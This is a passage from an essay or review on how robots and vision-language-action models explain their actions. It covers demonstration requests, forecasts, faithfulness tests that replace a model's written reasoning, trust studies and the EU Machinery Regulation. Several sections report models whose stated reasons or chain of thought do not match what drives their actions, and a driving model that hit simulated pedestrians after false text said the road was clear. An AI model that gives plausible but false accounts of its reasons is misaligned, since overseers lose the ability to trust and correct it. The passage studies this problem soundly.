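2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations, some of which took the feature into account and some of which ignored it.
3. It names the feature that people most likely neglected, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.
4. It learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but relies mainly on the new ones for the neglected feature.

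Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, after showing the movement it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. Only naming the feature improved what the robot learned, raising its score on a normalised scale by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot made no comment and by 0.016 when it showed its movement.

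The sentence alone did not produce this gain. Without the special treatment of the new demonstrations in the last step, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied that treatment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the treatment is justified only after the robot has named a feature, because otherwise the robot has no information about what its teacher was attending to. This seems right, and it means the sentence is useful partly because it lets the robot make an assumption about the teacher's attention.

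The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot asks about the laptop and the real problem is the mug. Naming the feature didn't make teaching feel like less work. Five people preferred to hear the feature, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. Those who saw the movement could point to a concrete flaw to fix, but they often misjudged which feature the robot needed help with.

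### Predicting the next move from reasons

If people could work out a robot's next action from its reasons, the robot might not need to give forecasts as well. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026), in *HiBRIDGE*, tested something close to this with a robot that talks to several people at once. Twenty people watched clips of the robot with two others, each stopped just before the robot spoke, and predicted whom it would address and what kind of thing it would say, such as a question or an answer. For four clips, they first read an explanation of the robot's next move with the move itself blanked out. For another four, they had no explanation.

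The explanations made no significant difference to how often people correctly predicted what the robot would do. When people compared two complete explanations of the same move, they preferred the one that followed the robot's decision step by step 45 times out of 80, and the one that treated it as a single decision 23 times. They liked both equally seven times and neither five times. A designer who asked only about preferences would have chosen the step-by-step style without learning that it did not significantly improve predictions.

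With so few people and clips, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nigro and colleagues point out that several moves were often plausible, which made the task hard with or without an explanation. But they blanked out the part that someone in the conversation would most want to know. A robot that turns to a person and says "I have a question for you" gives them time to get ready to answer, which an account of who has spoken most in the last minute would not.

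### When to leave the reason out

A guest who walks behind the kitchen robot as it pulls the dishwasher open also needs a prediction first. If the robot says "The door is coming down," the guest can step aside in time. The robot can give its reasons afterwards, if the guest is still interested.

The user may need to know a robot's limits before it does anything that calls for an explanation. Suppose the robot can't tell crystal from ordinary glass. If it says so when it receives the order, the user can take the crystal off the table before leaving the house. If it says so only when asked why it put the crystal in the dishwasher, that is still a good explanation, but the glasses may already be ruined.

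A supervisor who has to decide whether the robot may do the chore unattended needs to know how often things go wrong. Suppose it has broken two of the last 400 glasses it loaded. If breakages are independent and the rate stays the same, a robot that loads 12 glasses a night has about a 6 per cent chance of breaking at least one. Knowing why a particular glass broke, for example because the gripper was wet, might help the supervisor reduce that risk but wouldn't be enough to estimate it.

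Reasons are more useful when the listener may know something that the robot doesn't, as in the first convoy experiment. If the robot says only that the cups will be in by ten past six, nobody will correct its mistaken belief that the door is closed. People will also ask for the reason when a forecast surprises them, such as "I'll be finished at midnight."

Forecasts have the advantage that people can check them. Anyone who hears that the cups will be in by ten past six can look at the clock, and after a week they will have a fair idea of how reliable the robot's estimates are. They can also see that the dishwasher door is closed, but not whether that was really the robot's reason for going there.

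## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the kitchen robot runs on a learned policy that opens doors whenever the camera shows a handle. It opens the dishwasher before it fetches the cups and says, "I opened the door to save time." That was not the real reason, since the robot would have opened the dishwasher even if there had been no cups to load. The explanation still sounds sensible, because the robot would otherwise have reached a closed door with its hands full.

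The robot's explanation is unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names the factors that produced the action. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and truth about the world is a separate matter again. An explanation can have any one of these without the others:

| What the robot says | What happened | Plausible | True about the world | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
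| "I opened the door to save time" | The policy reacted to the handle, and opening the door did save time | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I opened the door because I saw a handle" | The policy reacted to the handle | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| "I went to the dishwasher because the door was closed" | A planner acted on a reflection, and the door was open | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who only watches the robot load cups can't tell whether it is saving time or reacting to handles, because both explanations fit. To find out, one has to watch it in situations where only one of them fits. If the robot also opens an oven that nobody is going to use, it isn't trying to save time. If it ignores a dishwasher that has no handle and opens with a push, that also suggests it is reacting to handles.

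"To save time" may still explain how the robot came to open doors. Perhaps its engineers rewarded the policy for finishing quickly, and it developed the habit because opening doors earned that reward. In Malle's scheme, this is part of the causal history of the action. It explains why the robot has the habit, but not what it responded to this evening.

### What each source of explanation can guarantee

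A planner or a belief-desire-intention program offers the strongest guarantee that a robot's stated reasons are the real ones. When a robot running one says it went to the dishwasher because the door was closed, it can report the same entry that its decision process tested. The explanation is then faithful to the decision, even if the entry is wrong about the door.

But the software that picks the entry can make mistakes, like the one in Wang and colleagues' published formula. And the guarantee covers only the robot's symbols. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) points out that planners have difficulty explaining how their symbolic knowledge comes from raw sensor readings. The robot can report that it believed the door was closed, but may have no record of what in the camera image led to that belief.

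When a language model writes explanations from a robot's logs, there is less assurance that the stated reasons are the real ones. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that stores a robot's execution logs in a database. When someone asks a question, a language model retrieves the relevant entries and turns them into an answer. The answer can be faithful only if the log records what caused the action and the model retrieves that record.

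The log of the handle-opening robot might show that the camera detected a handle at 6.01, that the door opened at 6.02 and that the job took 20 seconds less than usual. These facts are all true, but the log doesn't record which one led to the action. A language model could easily give the time saved as the reason, because people often give reasons of that kind. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the right data, the answers may sound plausible but have nothing to do with what the robot did.

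A designer can reduce this risk with templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for the program to fill. LeMasurier and colleagues compared templates with a language model as ways to generate explanations for a robot that runs on a behaviour tree. A template such as "I could not do [action] because [check] failed" prevents invented reasons, as long as the program fills the gaps from the tree's record. A language model can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it can also give reasons that the record doesn't support.

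Templates aren't automatically faithful, though. If a programmer wrote the template "I opened [object] to save time", the handle-opening robot would give the wrong reason every time. It seems sensible to take the reason from the robot's record and use the language model only for the wording.

Robots that run on a single neural network have no such record of reasons, and Marfil and colleagues consider the reasons for these robots' behaviour inaccessible. Some vision-language-action models do write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, but this text may not give the real reasons for the movement. The network receives both the text and the camera image when it produces the movement, and it may act on the image and ignore the text.

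### Why matching words and actions are not enough

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. They had an annotator compare the driving model Alpamayo's reasoning on 200 driving samples before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The model's planned paths often improved even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

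Under a strict definition of faithfulness, a driving model must go from what it observes to a description of the scene, then to a justification, a decision and finally a path, with each step depending only on the one before. If someone changed the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right, and the camera image could not restore the original plan.

This is hard to test during training, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the parts agree with one another:

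F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

In this formula, o is the observation, z₁ is the scene description, z₂ is the justification, z₃ is the decision and a is the path. Each R is 1 if the two items in brackets are consistent and 0 if they aren't, so a single inconsistency makes F zero. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful model would always score 1 if the judge were perfect. But a model that scores 1 may still be unfaithful, because it could compute the path directly from the image and generate a matching explanation separately.

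A definition of faithfulness that requires the words to influence the action is stricter than an explanation needs. A belief-desire-intention robot can explain its reasons faithfully after it has acted, when the words can no longer influence what it did. Text can also influence an action without describing what produced it. To test whether a robot's text influences its actions at all, researchers replace the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the robot acts differently.

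### Replacing the text in driving models

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in a simulator. ORION looked the most faithful when its text was only compared with its driving. What it wrote about speeding up or slowing down was compatible with how it drove 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo v1.5, the figure fell as low as 13 per cent on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the model braked early and its text kept calling for braking when the car was already crawling.

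Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that ORION had once written before braking, and inserted it at every step of another drive:

| Text given to ORION | Steps at which it planned to cover less ground | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| The original braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

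ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through the text's meaning. Text containing an instruction to accelerate even made ORION brake more. The text and the driving probably match because both depend on the same camera images.

Alpamayo v1.5 responded to what the text meant. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian cut the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, and a text about a stopped car cut it by 0.39 metres. A text with an instruction to accelerate added 0.08 metres. In complete simulated drives, the text about the car left it 20.1 metres behind where it would normally have been after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues also checked the method by removing each model's own text and putting it back, which changed nothing.

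A model that follows its text will also follow mistaken text. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in a simulated road and told Alpamayo that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four, but it always stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time. These effects are likely to be upper limits, because the simulator looks different from the real roads Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made it rely more on text than it normally would.

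Designers therefore face a trade-off. If the text controls the car, people can learn something about the car's decisions from the text, but a mistake in the text can cause a crash. If the car ignores the text, such mistakes do less harm, but the text is not a reliable explanation.

The plans of some driving models depend very little on either their written reasoning or the camera images. For *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained several models on records of human driving. They then replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible decision from a different scene. Its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene had about as little effect, lowering the score to 92.36.

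The model's planned manoeuvres mostly continued the car's recent motion, which it received as text. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of that motion, the model reversed its planned manoeuvre. Its explanation could still correctly justify a left turn while its plan was to turn right, and every output they inspected contained a contradiction of this kind. A passenger who read the explanation would have understood the traffic but been misled about where the car was going.

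### Replacing the text in robot arms

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm and rewrites its reasoning before every ten steps of movement. They ran the same 100 simulated tasks with different texts:

| Reasoning text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
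| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the model's own text was statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The text had some influence, because the gripper commands changed in 19 to 27 per cent of the edited stretches of movement, but not in the direction the new text described.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper did what the model wrote during normal operation. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and moved by no more than two millimetres in the remaining 76.1 per cent. Some of the cases with little movement may not be mismatches, since the robot may still be on its way to the bowl when the model writes "pick up the bowl". The opposite movements are harder to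 explain. When the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

The same researchers built a program that spots reasoning likely to be wrong and steers the model towards better wording. More accurate text improved driving in difficult scenarios but not the handling of objects. In object handling, the program raised DeepThinkVLA's share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but task success stayed at about 78 per cent. In driving, it raised Alpamayo's share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, and collisions in 300 difficult scenarios fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Over all 888 scenarios, the fall was small and not statistically significant.

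Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found one situation in which DeepThinkVLA does rely on the reasoning it writes. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot could tell which task to do only from the instruction. The model succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time with correct instructions and 11.5 per cent when the researchers swapped the names of objects, for instance by telling it to turn on the cream cheese box instead of the stove. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model writes for the correct one, success rose to 59.3 per cent.

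The results are consistent if the model uses its text mainly for information that it can't get elsewhere. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could identify the object from the instruction and locate it by sight. Trinh and colleagues removed that information, and the model got it from the text. Whether the robot's text influences its actions may therefore depend on the situation as well as the model, so a designer can't settle the question with a single test before sale.

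Mistaken reasoning can also help show whether a robot's stated reasons guide its actions. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) reports that when its robot wrongly reasons about where the food is, it reaches for the wrong place. This is better evidence than correct reasoning followed by a correct movement, because accurate vision could produce that movement without the text. It isn't conclusive, because a single vision error could have caused the faulty reasoning and the wrong movement separately.

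### From a stated intention to a stated reason

Even Alpamayo's results don't fully show that its stated reasons are the real ones. In one example from Karnik and colleagues, the corrected text is an instruction to stop at the line because the arrow for the car's lane is yellow, and the car then slows down. But it may be responding only to the instruction to stop, whatever the reason given. Testing the reason would require keeping the instruction but replacing the yellow arrow in the text with something irrelevant, or changing the traffic light itself and checking whether the model still wrote that it should stop.

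Suppose the handle-opening robot writes "I will open the door to save time" before it acts, and replacing that sentence with "I will leave the door closed" keeps the door closed. The sentence then controls the action, but if the robot writes it whenever it sees a handle, saving time is still not its reason for opening the door.

Foutter and colleagues came closer to testing the stated reasons by changing the scene. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of roads, and had another AI model judge whether the driving models mentioned the hazard and responded to it. Alpamayo 1.5 got both right, with the response matching the reasoning, in 4.6 per cent of cases. In one scene with a cyclist, its stated plan was to yield, but it steered without slowing down.

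Foutter and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for consistency between its observations, reasoning and path. On ordinary driving in Germany, 61.4 per cent of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. On the pictures with hazards, the new model got both parts right in 7.6 per cent of cases. They describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result, but with 66 pictures that is about five successes against three.

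A designer can also make the robot do what it has written. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a method that compares several possible movements with the written plan and picks one that should carry it out. A person standing nearby can then rely more on a statement such as "I will open the door", but the method does not make a stated reason such as "to save time" any more likely to be the real one.

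### What people trust and what does the work

Most studies of robots' explanations ask people what they think of the explanations, but people can't see whether a stated reason is the real one. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) examined eight studies of how people and robots read each other's states of mind. All eight met the paper's criterion for assessing plausibility, which required only that people evaluate the robot. None checked whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

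Edmonds and colleagues measured what made a robot work separately from what made people trust it. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles, some of which had safety caps. People wearing a glove with force sensors gave 64 demonstrations on three bottles, and the robot learned two things from them:

- A symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull.
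- A touch-based model learned to predict the next action from the position of the gripper and the forces on it.

A third program combined the two and chose the action that best fitted both the sequence so far and the current forces. The robot tried each bottle 31 times, including two bottles it hadn't encountered before. It did best with both components, because the push that unlocks a safety cap is hard to see but easy to feel.

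Edmonds and colleagues showed people the robot at work with different explanations and asked how much they trusted it. People then watched new attempts without explanations and predicted what the robot would do. Live displays of the robot's decisions increased trust more than a written summary, which said, for example, that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. People who saw the symbolic display trusted the robot, even though the robot needed its sense of touch to perform at its best.

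The symbolic display gave part of the real reason for the robot's actions, because the planner helped choose them. But it left out the forces, which also mattered. If the robot twists too early because it has misjudged how hard it is pressing, the display still shows a push followed by a twist, which is the right order, so an observer can't see what went wrong. A designer who used trust ratings to choose what explanations include would keep this display and drop the forces.

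The kitchen survey has a similar limitation. The researchers invented the imaginary robot's reasons, so the explanations could not be unfaithful. If the volunteers had compared "to save time" with "because I saw a handle", they would very likely have preferred "to save time", even if the handle was the real reason.

People's ratings may not capture their own trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) watched how people divided their attention between supervising a robot and doing another task. An explanation affected how they divided it at first, but the effect faded over repeated trials, and people's survey answers didn't reflect the changes in their trust.

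Ratings are still useful for choosing among explanations already known to be faithful. If the robot went to the dishwasher because the door was closed and its hands would be full, people can say which wording is clearer or whether they want to hear both facts, but they can't tell which facts the robot used.

### Is a useful simplification enough?

Some designers would object that this standard is too strict. A complete account of a neural network's decision would list billions of multiplications, and nobody could use it. Every explanation simplifies, including the ones people give of themselves, so it seems fairer to ask whether an explanation helps people predict the robot and respond to it. "To save time" does this quite well, because it leads the household to expect, correctly, that the robot will open the dishwasher before it fetches the cups. Dennett's intentional stance similarly attributes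 beliefs and desires to a system in order to predict its behavior.

An unfaithful reason fails in unusual cases, where people most need a good one. Suppose the house has a safety gate with a handle at the top of the stairs. Parents who think the robot opens doors to save time will assume it leaves the gate alone, because it has no work to do on the stairs. But the robot opens the gate because it sees the handle.

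Suppose the robot comes across 100 closed doors in a month and opens all of them, although this saves time in only 97 cases. The parents' explanation predicts its behaviour correctly 97 per cent of the time, but fails for the three doors that should have stayed closed. The explanation also suggests the wrong remedy. Telling the robot that there is no hurry would change nothing, whereas covering the handle would stop it from opening the door.

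If an explanation must also be useful in unusual cases, "to save time" is not a useful one, so part of the disagreement is about which cases to test. An experiment in which people predict a robot's behaviour only in ordinary situations would favour plausible reasons, whether or not they were the robot's real reasons.

Nor does the need for simplicity justify the robot's answer, "to save time". "I saw a handle" is just as short. Both answers leave out nearly everything that happened in the network, but "I saw a handle" doesn't give a false reason, and the parents could use it to predict what will happen at the gate.

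The designers' objection is stronger when no short faithful reason exists. A network may respond to a combination of shapes and colours that has no name. The robot could instead describe its habits, for example by saying "I usually open the dishwasher before I load it, but I can't tell you what sets this off." This would help people predict its behaviour on most days and would warn them not to rely on it at the gate.

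### Legal duties and a technical standard

Point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machines with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way they can understand.

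Under point 1.2.1, a machine of this kind must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year after collection, so that national authorities can check whether the machine meets the requirements.

A correction in 2023 set the date of application to 20 January 2027. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 includes one amendment, which the EU adopted in 2024, about goods needed in a crisis.

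The duty to explain appears among the rules on ergonomics, which are meant to reduce strain on the operator. It requires the robot to explain why it acts in a way the operator can understand, but doesn't expressly require the stated reason to be the real one. The handle-opening robot could tell its operator that it is going to open the door to save time, and record for the authorities that it detected a handle. An inspector who compared the two could notice the mismatch, but the operator would normally see only the explanation.

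The regulation may not apply to the kitchen robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a humanoid that loads the dishwasher is a household appliance. The regulation also excludes motor vehicles, so it wouldn't cover a car that ran on Alpamayo. It applies more clearly to a warehouse robot, provided that the robot's behaviour counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer might dispute this if the network stops learning before the robot is sold.

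The duty is also owed only to operators, so it gives a guest in the kitchen or a visitor to the warehouse no claim to an explanation.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets separate transparency scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, accident investigators and other groups. At the higher levels for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something or what it would do in a given situation. The levels for investigators concern the data the system records.

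A robot can score well on its explanations for users and badly on those for investigators, or the reverse. This is sensible, because a user in a hurry and an investigator after an accident need different amounts of detail. But a high score for users doesn't show that the robot's answers match its records. To check that, someone would have to compare the reason the robot gave the user with what it had registered at the time, and test whether it would have acted differently without that reason.
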